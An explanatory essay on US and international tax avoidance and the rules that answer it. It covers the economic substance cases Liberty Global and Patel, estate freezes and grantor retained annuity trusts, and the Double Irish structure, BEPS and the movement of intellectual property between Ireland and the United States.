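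The company had expected a patch. It revised the plan through sixteen versions while watching for new rules, and its executives knew that the Treasury Department had until June 30, 2019 to issue a regulation retroactive to January 2018, which it did. Liberty Global at first complied, reporting almost $2 billion of the earnings under GILTI and deducting only about $360 million. Two months later it filed an amended return claiming the full deduction, and it sued for a refund of close to $110 million before the IRS had finished its examination. In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado remarked that litigators were apparently starting to recommend this route because it bypasses the usual audit.

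In 2022 the district court struck down the retroactive regulation aimed at the scheme because the department had issued it without notice and comment, the same defect that courts found in the IRS's listing notices. The government then defeated the scheme under the economic substance doctrine, winning in October 2023 and again on appeal on April 21, 2026.

Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps neither changed its economic position nor served a substantial purpose besides tax, and argued only that the doctrine was not "relevant". Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) notes that the appeals court therefore did not explain how to apply the two tests. The IRS did not ask for a penalty and the court did not impose one, although Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* mentions a 40 percent penalty.

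### When the doctrine is relevant

Section 7701(o) applies only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", and it requires courts to decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the section. But before 2010, no court had used the word "relevant" in deciding whether to apply the doctrine. A district court concluded, "at the risk of tautology", that the doctrine applies when a transaction lacks economic substance.

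The Tax Court unanimously rejected that reading in *Patel*, in November 2025. Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon, owned two small captive insurers of the kind the IRS was trying to list. His businesses paid them just over $4.5 million in premiums over four years. They also kept their commercial insurance, which covered many of the same risks for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year. The Tax Court held that judges must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before applying the two tests. To decide this, it looked for earlier cases in which courts had applied the doctrine to similar transactions, and found several about insurance. In one, a company had routed premiums through an outside insurer to its own thinly funded subsidiary in Bermuda. Patel's arrangement failed both tests, and the court upheld the penalty, at the 40 percent rate for two of the years.

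Two of the three judges in *Liberty Global* called the dispute over a separate finding "a red herring". In their view, the doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer uses the tax code mechanically to get a benefit Congress did not intend, and Liberty Global had not argued that Congress intended the benefit it claimed.

Judge Allison Eid dissented. She would apply the doctrine only when the provision granting the benefit uses a term that depends on economic reality or motive, such as "loss", "interest" or "reorganization". Somebody who claims a loss must actually have lost something, but the code lets people choose when to sell. In *Cottage Savings* (1991) the Supreme Court allowed a savings association to claim losses on a sale it had made for tax reasons, even though the sale barely changed its economic position. Eid also noted that the government would have taxed Liberty Global's new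 earnings if the sale had taken place on December 31. She argued that the government could not call the same earnings artificial just because the sale took place on December 28.

This is a good answer to the charge that the earnings were fake, but it does not address the district court's finding that Congress meant the deduction only for earnings exempt from GILTI. Eid replied that judges should not correct Congress's drafting errors. On her view, Congress would have to patch each such gap after someone had used it.

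Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) defends the majority. Townsend argues that "relevant" adds no separate requirement, because the statute only supplies some detailed rules for a doctrine courts already had. He adds that the penalty also covers transactions that fail "any similar rule of law", so a taxpayer might owe it even if section 7701(o) did not apply.

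The Tax Court's approach might have led to the same result in *Liberty Global*. The third step exchanged a business for shares and debt, and courts had already applied the doctrine to exchanges with subsidiaries in the double-deduction cases. The approaches differ more for a scheme without close precedents. If relevance depends on earlier cases, its first user can argue that no court has applied the doctrine to anything like it. Jones allowed for such cases by noting that courts remain as free as they were before 2010 to identify new contexts for the doctrine.

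Because the Tax Court follows the appeals court for each taxpayer's region, it may now have to decide the doctrine's relevance differently for taxpayers in Colorado and Texas. In 2010, Congress had hoped to make the doctrine more uniform.

Liberty Global asked for a rehearing, with support from several business groups. The Tenth Circuit refused on August 17, 2026, with Eid and two other judges dissenting. A losing party normally has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take a case, and the Court can extend this by up to 60 days. There was no public sign of a petition by early December.

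### Defining the transaction

A court's ruling can depend on how many steps it counts as one transaction. The House report gave examples of basic business choices that the doctrine should not disturb, such as financing a company with debt instead of shares. Liberty Global argued that its plan was exempt because it included steps of this kind. The majority replied that if one ordinary step could protect a whole plan, taxpayers would soon include one in every scheme.

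This resembles what opponents of codification had feared, except that the target was a list of examples in a committee report rather than the statute itself. Liberty Global raised the argument in court, but it may not have had the list in mind when it designed the plan.

The courts were also not entirely consistent about which steps to group together. They considered all four when deciding that the doctrine was relevant, but the district court disregarded only the first three, so the $2.4 billion gain from the fourth, the sale, was still taxable. Liberty Global objected that the doctrine should apply to all of the steps or to none, but it had raised the point too late. The objection has some force. By the control test of Borek and colleagues, the sale was no more substantial than the other steps, because the British parent controlled the Belgian business before and after it. But the gain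 reflected years of real growth in that business, whereas the earnings came from a few days of paperwork.

### Invented business purposes

Taxpayers can write down a business purpose after choosing a scheme for its tax benefits. An adviser to Patel drew up a business plan for his first insurer only after Patel had decided to create it. Under the plan, premiums would stay within $1.2 million a year, the limit for the tax break, and were projected at about $1,145,000 for the first year. The emails were so candid that the court easily recognized the tax motive. In one, Patel's assistant asked for "the max" that he could pay in.

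Better-advised taxpayers will presumably write fewer such emails. Covington expects the IRS to examine companies' internal planning papers closely, which gives companies another reason to be careful about what they write. But a transaction must pass both tests, so even a convincing purpose does not help if the transaction did not change the taxpayer's economic position. Jones held that failing the effect test was enough to defeat Patel's claim.

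### Uncertainty for ordinary planning

Many legitimate choices would also fail the two tests. Investors sell losing shares in December to claim the loss, and owners choose how the tax system will classify their businesses. Congress offers tax credits for investments that would lose money without them. An appeals court warned in *Sacks* (1995) that if the government treated such investments as shams, it would take back "with the executive hand" what Congress had given. An honest taxpayer therefore needs to know in advance when the doctrine is relevant, especially because good faith is no defence to the penalty.

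The majority's standard offers limited guidance. PwC's *US Court of Appeals rules against Liberty Global* predicts disputes over what Congress intended, because detailed provisions often seem to allow the result the government opposes. Business groups supporting the rehearing said the ruling gave the IRS a blank check to challenge routine transactions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*. That overstates the ruling, because the company admitted that the main steps of its plan had no purpose besides tax. But a company that makes no such admission cannot tell from the opinion how much business purpose it needs.

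Owners of small insurers have a clearer warning since *Patel*. Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Tax Court approved a 40 percent penalty in the case of Curtis Kadau, who owned a metal coating business and a small captive insurer. Kadau had conceded that the economic substance doctrine was relevant.

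## Estate freezes and grantor retained annuity trusts

The economic substance doctrine applies to income tax, but rich American families also face taxes when they pass on their wealth, and disputes over those taxes are mostly about what the property is worth. Congress enacted an estate tax in 1916 and later added a gift tax, because people could otherwise avoid the estate tax by giving everything away on their deathbeds. Both taxes now have a rate of 40 percent, and since 2026 a person has been able to pass on $15 million tax-free (Galle, Gamage and Lord, *Taxing Dynasties*, 2025).

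In an estate freeze, the owner of an asset keeps a fixed claim on it and gives her children the right to its future growth. She owes gift tax on that right's value on the day of the gift, and her estate later owes tax only on the fixed claim. The family therefore pays less tax if she can put a lower value on the right to growth.

### The preferred-stock freeze

Suppose a woman owns a company worth $10 million and swaps her shares for preferred and common stock. The preferred stock entitles her to the first $9.5 million if the company is sold, and to a dividend of $950,000 a year. The owner of the common stock gets the rest. An appraiser values the preferred stock at $9.5 million, so when she gives her children the common stock, she reports a gift of $500,000.

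The dividend is noncumulative, so if the company skips it one year, it never has to make it up. She controls the company, so she decides whether to pay it. The table shows the position after ten years if the company earns 10 percent a year and she earns the same on any dividends she receives.

| After ten years | Dividends paid | Dividends skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Children's common stock | $1.3 million | $16.4 million |
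| Her preferred stock | $9.5 million | $9.5 million |
| Her dividends, reinvested | $15.1 million | $0 |
| Total | $25.9 million | $25.9 million |

If the company pays the dividends, the children earn a normal return on a $500,000 gift. If it skips them, another $15.1 million reaches the children without gift or estate tax. At the top 1990 estate tax rate of 55 percent, that would save the family about $8.3 million.

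The Treasury Department objected only to the second outcome. Michael Graetz, then a senior tax official there, explained its view at a June 1990 hearing recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Estate Freezes* (1991). The law required appraisers to use the price an unrelated buyer would pay an unrelated seller. An outsider who held the preferred stock would insist on the dividends, but a mother who wants her children to have the money will not. Planners also gave the owner other rights that she would never use, such as the right to force a liquidation. Each right raised the appraised value of the preferred stock and lowered that of the gift.

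### The broad rule of 1987

In 1987 Congress responded with section 2036(c), about half a page long. It applied when someone gave away a disproportionately large share of an enterprise's potential growth but kept income or other rights in it. Her taxable estate then included the whole enterprise, valued at her death. In the example, the estate would owe tax on the children's common stock as well as on her preferred stock.

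The appraiser's figure no longer mattered much, but the rule also covered honest freezes. Even if an owner had valued the gift correctly and taken every dividend, her estate would still owe tax on the growth in what she had given her children. Senator William Roth complained that it had become easier to pass property to a stranger than to one's children. Senator David Boren called the law "unintelligible to even the most sophisticated counsel".

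Senator Tom Daschle doubted that the abuse had been common. Graetz could not tell the senators how many freezes there had been before 1987, because people who thought they had made no taxable gift did not report one. He shared many of the concerns about the rule's reach but opposed repealing it without a replacement. The department expected such a repeal to cost $1.02 billion over 1991–95.

### The approved forms of 1990

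Daschle suggested a law that would allow everything except a list of abuses. Graetz replied that planners would be discussing ways around such a list at the first tax conference after the law passed. He preferred to list the rights an appraiser could count and treat most others as worthless. He hoped this would be a permanent solution.

Later that year Congress repealed section 2036(c) retroactively and replaced it with sections 2701 to 2704. FindLaw's *New Chapter 14 Rules Affect Buy-Sell Agreements* notes that the committee reports blamed the old statute's complexity, breadth and vagueness for impeding the transfer of family businesses. The new sections divided the subject as follows:

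- Section 2701 covers preferred stock and similar interests in family businesses. It generally counts a right to dividends only if they are fixed and cumulative, and it can add tax later if the company pays them too late. It also values the common stock at no less than 10 percent of the company's equity.
- Section 2702 covers trusts in which the giver keeps an interest.
- Section 2703 covers options and agreements that let relatives buy shares at a set price, which may be far below the market price.
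- Section 2704 covers rights that lapse, such as a partner's right to force a liquidation, if it ends when he dies. In 1987 the Tax Court had let the value of such a right escape tax entirely.

Under section 2701, the noncumulative preferred stock in the example would be valued at zero, so the woman would have made a taxable gift of $10 million. If the preferred stock were cumulative, the gift would be at least $1 million.

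Section 2702 targeted the grantor retained income trust, or GRIT, which the New York lawyer Richard Covey had publicised in 1984. A father would put growth stock in a trust for his children and keep the right to its income for a number of years. IRS tables valued that right by assuming a standard return. If the assumed return was 10 percent, ten years of income from $1 million of stock was worth about $614,000, so the taxable gift was only $386,000. But the stock paid almost no dividends, so nearly all its value went to the children.

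According to the Senate's explanation of the bill, quoted in the United States Tax Court's *Audrey J. Walton v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2000), the official valuation tables were based on averages. Taxpayers chose which property to give and when, so they could pick the cases in which the tables were wrong. The bill therefore treated the giver's retained interest as worthless unless it took an easily valued form, such as a fixed annuity. But Congress kept the tables for valuing the annuity.

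### A two-year annuity trust

A grantor retained annuity trust, or GRAT, uses the approved form. The owner puts an asset into a trust, which pays her fixed amounts for some years and then gives whatever is left to her children. The taxable gift is the value of the asset minus the present value of the annuity. The official discount rate is 120 percent of a federal interest rate.

Suppose she contributes $10 million of stock for two years when the official rate is 5 percent. An annual payment of A has a present value of

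A/1.05 + A/1.05² = 1.8594A.

If A is about $5.378 million, the annuity is worth $10 million and the taxable gift is close to zero. Suppose the stock actually grows 15 percent a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | $10,000,000 | $6,121,951 |
| Growth | $1,500,000 | $918,293 |
| Payment to the owner | −$5,378,049 | −$5,378,049 |
| Value at the end | $6,121,951 | $1,662,195 |

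The children receive about $1.66 million, and the family saves $665,000 of gift tax at the 40 percent rate.

If the stock grows by less than 5 percent a year, the trust runs out of assets while paying the annuity, and the owner gets everything back. Covey says in FA Mag's *Accidental Tax Break Saves Wealthiest Americans $100 Billion* that a failed trust costs only the lawyer's fees, typically $5,000 to $10,000.

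A more accurate official rate would not remove this advantage. Suppose the stock is equally likely to gain 15 percent a year or lose 5 percent a year. Its average growth matches the official rate, but the children gain $1.66 million if it rises and lose nothing if it falls, so their expected gain is $830,000.

Short trusts work well because later losses cannot cancel earlier gains. If the stock gains 15 percent a year for two years and then loses 15 percent a year for two more, a four-year trust with equal payments leaves nothing, while a two-year trust delivers the $1.66 million before the fall. The owner can put each payment she receives into a new trust. A short term also reduces the risk that she dies before it ends, in which case most or all of the trust's assets return to her taxable estate.

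Owners can also put each holding in its own trust. Suppose one $5 million holding gains 15 percent a year and another loses 15 percent. Separate trusts would pass about $831,000 from the first holding to the beneficiaries, while a single trust holding both would pass nothing.

### The *Walton* case

The IRS at first insisted that a grantor retained annuity trust always involved a taxable gift. If the owner dies during the term, the trust usually pays the rest of the annuity to her estate. But an example in the regulations counted only the payments due in her lifetime as hers, so the chance of her death reduced the annuity's value and left part of the transfer taxable as a gift.

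In April 1993 Covey created two trusts for Audrey Walton, a former sister-in-law of the founder of Wal-Mart. Each held $100 million of the company's stock and was to pay her 49.35 percent of that amount for the first year and 59.22 percent for the second. The regulations let the payments rise by up to 20 percent a year, which keeps more of the stock in the trust for longer. The share price fell from $27.69 to $25.19 by July 1994 and recovered only partly. By June 1995 each trust had paid her everything it held and was still $14.5 million short, so nothing was left for her daughters.

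The IRS nevertheless valued each gift at $3.8 million and demanded about $4.5 million in total tax. Walton eventually put each gift at $6,195. In December 2000 the Tax Court agreed with her approach and struck down the example. It reasoned that Walton had kept the whole two-year annuity, because nobody can make a gift to her own estate, and that Congress had approved annuities for a fixed term. The IRS accepted the result in Notice 2003-72, according to Riker's *IRS Accepts "Zero Value" Gift To GRAT* (2016).

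The IRS's rule had made failure expensive because an owner could owe tax on a gift that never arrived. In the $10 million example, a gift of the same proportion would be about $382,000. An owner who had used up her exemption would pay about $153,000 in tax on it and would not get the money back if the stock fell. After *Walton*, she could set the taxable gift close to zero and risk little more than her legal fees.

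### Use by the very wealthy

The casino owner Sheldon Adelson and his wife created at least 25 GRATs. *FA Mag* reports, based on calculations from securities filings, that they passed at least $7.9 billion to their family this way and avoided $2.8 billion of gift tax. Adelson put more stock into new trusts after his company's share price fell by over 90 percent in 2008, and the trusts gained when the price recovered. A JPMorgan banker had a client who had set up 89 GRATs.

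In *More Than Half of America's 100 Richest People Exploit Special Trusts*, Ernsthausen, Bandler and colleagues (2021) analysed confidential tax records for the news organisation ProPublica and found that most of the 100 richest Americans had used GRATs or other trusts to avoid estate tax. They probably undercounted, because they included only people whose records or public filings named such a trust. Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple's founder, passed on about half a billion dollars through such trusts. Her lawyer said the money would let her heirs pay estate tax on property such as art without selling stock that she meant for charity.

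The total cost is much less certain. Covey estimated in 2013 that the trusts might have cost the government more than $100 billion since 2000, about a third of what it had collected in estate and gift taxes. Nobody can check that estimate directly, because taxpayers do not have to report how much a GRAT finally passes on. The IRS estimated that people filed about 1,946 gift tax returns for new GRATs in 2009. If that was a typical year, Covey's figure implies about $4 million of lost tax per return, which at a 40 percent rate means roughly $10 million passed on. That is possible if a few enormous trusts raise the average.

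### Attempts to close the gap

Starting in 2009, President Obama's budgets proposed a minimum term of ten years for grantor retained annuity trusts. Good and bad investment years would have offset each other more often, and older owners would have run a serious risk of dying before the term ended, though the risk would have been lower for a founder in her thirties. Later budgets added a minimum taxable gift, which reached 25 percent of the contribution for large trusts. A $10 million contribution would have meant a taxable gift of $2.5 million and up to $1 million of tax, due even if the children ended up with nothing. Congress adopted neither proposal.

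In 2016 the Treasury Department proposed regulations under section 2704 to limit valuation discounts. As Galle and colleagues explain, a 1 percent share of a family partnership that owns a $100 million business might be valued at only $700,000, because an outsider would pay less for a share without control. Such discounts also increase what a GRAT can leave for the children. If $10 million of partnership shares is valued at $7 million, the annuity falls to $3.76 million a year. If the partnership supplies the cash for the annuity and its assets grow by 15 percent a year, the children are left with assets worth about $5.1 million instead of $1.66 million. The department withdrew the proposal in 2017, calling its approach unworkable.

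A 2021 House proposal, which Congress did not enact, would have left GRATs legal but much less useful. ProPublica reported that it exempted existing trusts, so law firms urged clients to create new ones quickly. The proposal also exempted a similar trust that pays its annuity to charity.

An owner can also freeze her estate without an annuity by selling stock to a trust for a note at the lowest permitted interest rate, so that growth above that rate goes to her heirs. Galle and colleagues argue that both techniques usually protect wealth for only one generation. They are more concerned about trusts exempt from the tax on transfers that skip a generation, because an exemption used when the trust receives its assets also covers all later growth. By their most conservative estimate, such trusts hold at least $4.1 trillion that should be taxable.

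GRATs with almost no taxable gift therefore remain legal. *The IRS Is Cracking Down on a Favorite Way the Ultrawealthy Pass On Money* (Speck, 2026) describes a Tax Court case about owners who swap assets with their trusts, but notes that the basic structure works. Senator Ron Wyden told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that Democrats intended to close the gap, according to Charter'97's *The U.S. Is Targeting Billionaires' "Favorite Tax Loophole"* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

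### Why Congress repealed the broad rule and kept the precise one

Part of the answer is political. Section 2036(c) worried many owners of ordinary businesses, and associations of grocers, car dealers and hardware retailers submitted their views to the 1990 hearing. The estate tax then applied to only about 1 percent of people who died, but many more could imagine owing it. GRATs harm no identifiable group, and no public account shows their cost. Covey and the law professor Edward McCaffery both say that the few who benefit from GRATs include the donors that politicians of both parties depend on.

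Section 2036(c) was also flawed because it taxed the growth of gifts that people had valued correctly. A task force of lawyers proposed a narrower standard, which assumed that a parent would not use certain rights against the children's interests. The Treasury Department rejected the proposal because it thought appraisers would not know how to apply the assumption, and because the proposal covered too few rights and left out trusts.

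Graetz's list of approved rights made it harder to invent a new kind of preferred stock, but it also protected anyone who used an approved form, whatever the result. The Tax Court applied this logic in *Walton*, saying that the IRS could ignore an interest in the wrong form even if it had the same practical effect as an approved one, but had to accept an annuity in the right form.

The opportunity also depended on section 2702 having no minimum value for the gift. Section 2701 is precise too, but it sets a minimum and checks later whether the company pays its dividends. The Senate prepared the bill in such a hurry that it did not print a formal committee report, and Fredric Grundeman, who helped draft it at the Treasury, later said that the drafters had not recognised the potential for abuse. If they had applied section 2701's 10 percent minimum to trusts, the owner in the example would have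 had to report a gift of $1 million and risk up to $400,000 of tax on each attempt.

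## The Double Irish, BEPS and the movement of intellectual property

When one subsidiary of a multinational sells a patent to another, tax law requires an arm's length price, the price that unrelated companies would agree on. But few comparable sales exist for a new drug or a search algorithm, so the group has a lot of freedom in choosing the price. The owner of a patent or brand collects the royalties and usually pays tax on them where it is resident. A group can therefore shift profit to a low-tax country by selling the rights cheaply to a subsidiary there, without moving any staff.

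Before 2018 the United States taxed its companies' foreign profits at 35 percent, but usually only when a foreign subsidiary sent the money home. American companies therefore gained by placing the foreign rights to their intellectual property in a subsidiary that paid almost no tax abroad. Many technology and drug companies did this through a structure called the Double Irish.

### How the Double Irish worked

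The Double Irish relied on a difference between American and Irish rules on where a company is resident for tax. The Tax Adviser's *Reports of the Double Irish's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2015) explains that American law uses the place of incorporation, while Irish law used, for certain companies, the place from which managers controlled the company. The IRS therefore treated a company incorporated in Dublin and managed from Bermuda as Irish, but the Irish authorities treated it as resident in Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax.

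The group also needed a second, ordinary Irish company to do business with customers. The arrangement had five steps:

1. The American parent sold the Bermuda-managed company the right to use its technology outside the United States. The two agreed to share the cost of developing it further, which made the Bermuda-managed company a co-developer with its own claim to the profits.
2. The Bermuda-managed company licensed the technology to the ordinary Irish company, its subsidiary, which sold products in Europe and elsewhere.
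3. The subsidiary paid most of its revenue back as a royalty. It deducted the royalty and paid the Irish rate of 12.5 percent on the small profit that remained.
4. The royalty travelled through a Dutch company. International Tax Review's *TP mazes and the global tax for multinational companies* describes how Google used this link to avoid a 20 percent Irish withholding tax, which did not apply to royalties paid within the European Union. Ireland relaxed the tax in 2010, and groups could then do without the Dutch company.
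5. The parent asked the IRS to disregard the subsidiary as a separate company.

The last step avoided subpart F, a set of American rules that immediately tax some payments between related foreign companies. The 1996 classification rules let the group treat the subsidiary as part of its owner for American tax purposes. The IRS then disregarded the royalty between them, although Ireland still allowed the deduction. Samarakoon (2023), in *The Effect of the Closure of the Double Irish Arrangement*, used confidential American tax returns to count the Irish companies that groups had classified this way. The number rose from 159 to 1,991 in 1997, the first year of the new rules.

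Suppose customers in Germany pay $100 for online advertising. The Irish subsidiary spends $20 on staff and computers and pays a $72 royalty, which leaves a profit of $8, on which it owes $1 of Irish tax. The Dutch company passes the royalty on, less a negligible fee. The Bermuda-managed company pays $12 to the American parent as its share of research costs and keeps $60 untaxed. The group has earned $68 and paid $1 in tax. If the parent had kept the rights and collected the royalty itself, it would also have owed $21 of American tax on the $60.

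In principle the parent had only deferred the $21. But the 2017 tax act charged a one-time tax on profits built up abroad, at 15.5 percent for cash and 8 percent for other assets. A group that had waited therefore owed at most $9.30.

Samarakoon identified 134 American groups that probably used the structure in 2014. She estimates that they moved between $1.2 trillion and $1.4 trillion of profit through it from 1998 to 2018.

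### The fifteen actions

In 2013 the OECD began its project on base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS), and in October 2015 it published reports on fifteen actions.

| Action | Subject | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital business | No agreement on a new way to tax profits |
| 2 | Mismatches between countries' rules | Deny a deduction if a mismatch leaves the income untaxed |
| 3 | Foreign subsidiaries | Advice on taxing parents on income kept in low-tax subsidiaries |
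| 4 | Interest | Limit deductions to a share of earnings |
| 5 | Special tax regimes | Tie patent tax breaks to research the company itself carried out |
| 6 | Treaty abuse | Deny treaty benefits to arrangements made to obtain them |
| 7 | Taxable presence | Make it harder to sell in a country without being taxable there |
| 8–10 | Prices within a group | Allocate profit according to work, assets and risk |
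| 11 | Measurement | Collect better data on profit shifting |
| 12 | Disclosure | Template for reporting schemes |
| 13 | Reports by country | Large groups tell tax authorities their profit and tax in each country |
| 14 | Disputes | Resolve conflicts between tax authorities faster |
| 15 | Treaty changes | One convention that amends many treaties at once |

Countries that joined the project committed themselves to minimum standards under Actions 5, 6, 13 and 14. Much of the rest was advice.

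Action 2 applies when two countries classify the same payment or company differently. A French subsidiary might pay its foreign parent a return on a security that France treats as debt and the parent's country treats as shares. The subsidiary deducts interest, and the parent receives a tax-free dividend. Under Action 2, France would refuse the deduction, and if it did not, the parent's country would tax the income. The rule is less effective against payments to a country without an income tax, because the income would go untaxed there under any classification.

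Action 6 targets companies that groups set up in a country only to use its tax treaties. It offers a purpose test, under which a company loses a treaty benefit if obtaining it was one of the arrangement's principal purposes, unless the benefit fits the treaty's aims. Countries can add or substitute a list of conditions like those in American treaties, such as running an active business. *The Tax Adviser* warned in 2015 that a group might meet such conditions by hiring a few full-time employees, or simply because its parent was listed on a stock exchange.

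Actions 8 to 10 targeted the idea that legal ownership alone entitles a company to profit. Under the OECD's revised pricing guidelines of 2017, a subsidiary's share of profit has to reflect the work it does, the assets it uses and the risks it bears. A Bermuda-managed company without engineers could no longer justify keeping $60 of every $100. The guidelines use real activity, which is expensive to move, as a proxy for where profit belongs. But many American groups already had large offices and factories in Ireland, so they could meet much of what the guidelines required by moving their patents there.

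### Closing the structure, 2014 to 2020

On October 14, 2014, Ireland's finance minister, Michael Noonan, announced the end of the Double Irish, as Smith (2014) reported in *Ireland closes notorious "Double Irish" tax loophole*. From January 1, 2015, Ireland would treat any newly incorporated Irish company as resident there by default. Existing structures could continue until the end of 2020. Oxfam Ireland objected that ten weeks' notice gave any company time to create a Double Irish before the deadline and use it for six years.

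Tax Research UK's *Ireland ends one era of abuse* (2014) predicted that companies would spend the exemption period looking for a replacement. *The Tax Adviser* pointed to one within a year. Ireland's tax treaties override its ordinary residence rule, and most of them assign a company that could be resident in either country to the one where its managers control it. A group could therefore keep an Irish company and manage it from a low-tax treaty country instead of Bermuda.

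Small differences in treaty wording decided which countries would work. The treaty with the United Arab Emirates promised a residence certificate to a company incorporated "and" managed there, which might exclude an Irish one. The treaty with Bahrain had "or" in the same place. Malta looked promising because a foreign-incorporated company managed there was taxed only on income it received in Malta, and because EU law removed the withholding tax on royalties.

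The Maltese version became known as the Single Malt. It differed from the Double Irish almost only in where its managers were located, so it is a clear example of a nearest unblocked strategy. It remained available for nearly four years after Ireland closed the Double Irish to new users. In November 2018, Ireland and Malta agreed to stop treating such companies as Maltese, and gave existing users until September 2019.

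### Into Ireland

Ireland had also made it attractive to own intellectual property there. A company that buys such property, even from another company in its group, can deduct the cost over several years from the income the property earns. These deductions are called capital allowances.

Suppose the Irish subsidiary in the example buys the rights from the Bermuda-managed company for $600 and deducts $60 a year for ten years. It no longer pays a royalty, but its taxable profit is still $8 and its Irish tax is still $1. The seller owes nothing on the sale because Bermuda does not tax it. The subsidiary's Irish tax rises to $8.50 only when the deductions run out. For purchases since October 2017, Ireland has capped the deductions at 80 percent of the income from the property, which would raise the tax to $2.50 a year while the deductions last.

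Apple used this route. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Luck of the Irish*, Apple moved its rights for sales outside the Americas to a subsidiary in Jersey, and its main Irish subsidiary then bought them. The purchase gave the Irish company a deduction of around €20 billion a year, worth €2.5 billion in tax at the 12.5 percent rate. The company could also deduct interest on the money it notionally borrowed within the group to pay for the rights. FM Magazine's *Corporate filings show global tax deal leaves billion-dollar loopholes* reports that Adobe and Oracle each gained more than $10 billion of deductions from intellectual property transactions.

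These transfers distorted Ireland's national accounts. In July 2016 the statistics office reported that the economy had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015, later revised to 24.6 percent. Economists traced most of the jump to Apple. The economist Paul Krugman called the reported growth "leprechaun economics". The office now publishes a modified measure of national income that leaves out, among other things, the depreciation of intellectual property.

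### Back to the United States

Other groups moved their rights to the United States. Google's parent, Alphabet, told Fortune (2020) that it would license its intellectual property "from the US, not Bermuda". The 2017 tax act had made this much cheaper. It cut the corporate rate to 21 percent, and a deduction known as FDII lowered the rate to 13.125 percent on American companies' profits from serving foreign customers with technology owned at home. The GILTI rate on foreign subsidiaries' profits was 10.5 percent, with a credit for 80 percent of the foreign tax. Samarakoon calculates that the two measures reduced the advantage of the Double Irish from about 33 percentage points to less than 3.

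The table applies these rates, in force from 2018 to 2025, to the $100 of German revenue. It leaves out GILTI's exemption for tangible assets and assumes that American law allows no deduction for the Irish purchase.

| Owner of the rights | Irish tax | American tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bermuda-managed company | $1.00 | $6.34 | $7.34 |
| Irish company, full deductions | $1.00 | $6.34 | $7.34 |
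| Irish company, deductions used up | $8.50 | $0.34 | $8.84 |
| American parent | $1.00 | $7.92 | $8.92 |

A group that moved its rights from Bermuda to Ireland with full deductions therefore paid no more than before, while one that moved them to the United States paid about $1.60 more. The difference could be much larger, because GILTI pooled foreign taxes from all countries. A group with spare credits from high taxes in, say, Japan could use them to cancel the $6.34, so its Irish structure might cost only $1. This helps explain why groups chose different destinations after the same Irish reform.

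### What the royalty data show

Most royalties leaving Ireland used to go to places such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. Coffey's *Opening Statement* (2022) to a European Parliament hearing reports that royalty payments to the United States averaged €8 billion a year in the five years before 2020, then jumped to €53 billion in 2020 and €90 billion in 2021. Boller, Luo and Sun (2024), in *The End of the Double Irish*, put these payments at more than €114 billion.

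American trade statistics do not show this increase. According to The Currency, an Irish business publication, they recorded around $20 billion a year in royalties from Ireland from 2019 to 2021. The blog Economic Incentives (2023) doubts that officials simply recorded the royalties as another kind of service, because the American figure for all services sold to Ireland, $85 billion, was also too low. *Unpacking Discrepancies in American and Irish Royalty Reporting* (Moore and Santacreu, 2024) concludes that the end of the Double Irish appears to be driving the increase in the Irish figures.

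Tax returns support the Irish side of this dispute. Samarakoon found that the 134 likely users of the Double Irish reported $59 billion more in royalties to the IRS in 2020 than in 2019. Her figure covers royalties from every country, but it is close to the rise in the Irish data and hard to reconcile with a flat American series.

She also compared these groups with 268 similar ones that had not used the structure, since the 2017 act affected both. Royalties in the two sets followed similar trends through 2019. In 2020 the average user reported $609 million more in royalties than the comparison implied. The effect was no longer statistically significant when she used logarithms, which give less weight to the largest values, so a few very large companies account for most of the increase.

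The $59 billion equals 31 to 38 percent of the profit that went through the structure in 2018, and Samarakoon concludes that at least 62 percent stayed abroad. That is probably too high as a lasting figure, because she treats 2020 as the first year after full closure. The exemption ran until the end of that year, and royalties to the United States rose by another €37 billion in 2021, according to the Irish data. Her finding that companies made little use of the long notice period holds up better, since they kept the structure almost until the last permitted year.

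### Whether tax rose or moved

Ireland's corporate tax receipts rose from €4.6 billion in 2014 to €23.8 billion in 2023. *More revenue and more concentration* (Cronin, 2025) reports that foreign multinationals paid 84 percent of the 2023 total. Receipts reached €32.9 billion in 2025, excluding back taxes that an EU court had ordered Apple to pay, according to *Irish Corporate Tax Intake Rises Despite Trump Reshoring Vow* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026). *Ireland's corporate tax cake gets bigger* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the finance department expected receipts for the year to beat its €35.3 billion forecast by "a wide margin".

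Only part of this growth comes from the closure. The companies' worldwide profits also grew, and the latest figures include payments under the 15 percent global minimum tax. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) attributes the record receipts of November 2026 to that tax and to strong earnings in the technology sector. Still, *The Luck of the Irish* calls the end of the Double Irish "a boon to Ireland". Profits that used to pass through Ireland to Bermuda now often stay in Ireland and become taxable as the deductions run out.

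The United States gained profit but less tax than one might expect. Boller and colleagues found that American groups with Irish subsidiaries now report a larger share of their income at home but pay a smaller share of their tax there. In their sample of 30 large companies linked to Ireland, the FDII deduction accounted for 42 percent of the gap in 2023 between tax at the full American rate and the tax reported. The discount it offered had attracted some of the intellectual property to the United States.

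Coffey considers the new pattern an improvement because much of the royalty income now goes to the country where engineers developed the technology. This is true of Alphabet and Nvidia, which hold their intellectual property in the United States, but less true of Microsoft. Setser and Weilandt report in *The U.S. Corporate Tax Base That Now Resides in Ireland* that Microsoft booked over 80 percent of its $62.5 billion of foreign profit in Ireland in its 2026 financial year. It paid $6.5 billion in tax there and $6.25 billion to the US Treasury.

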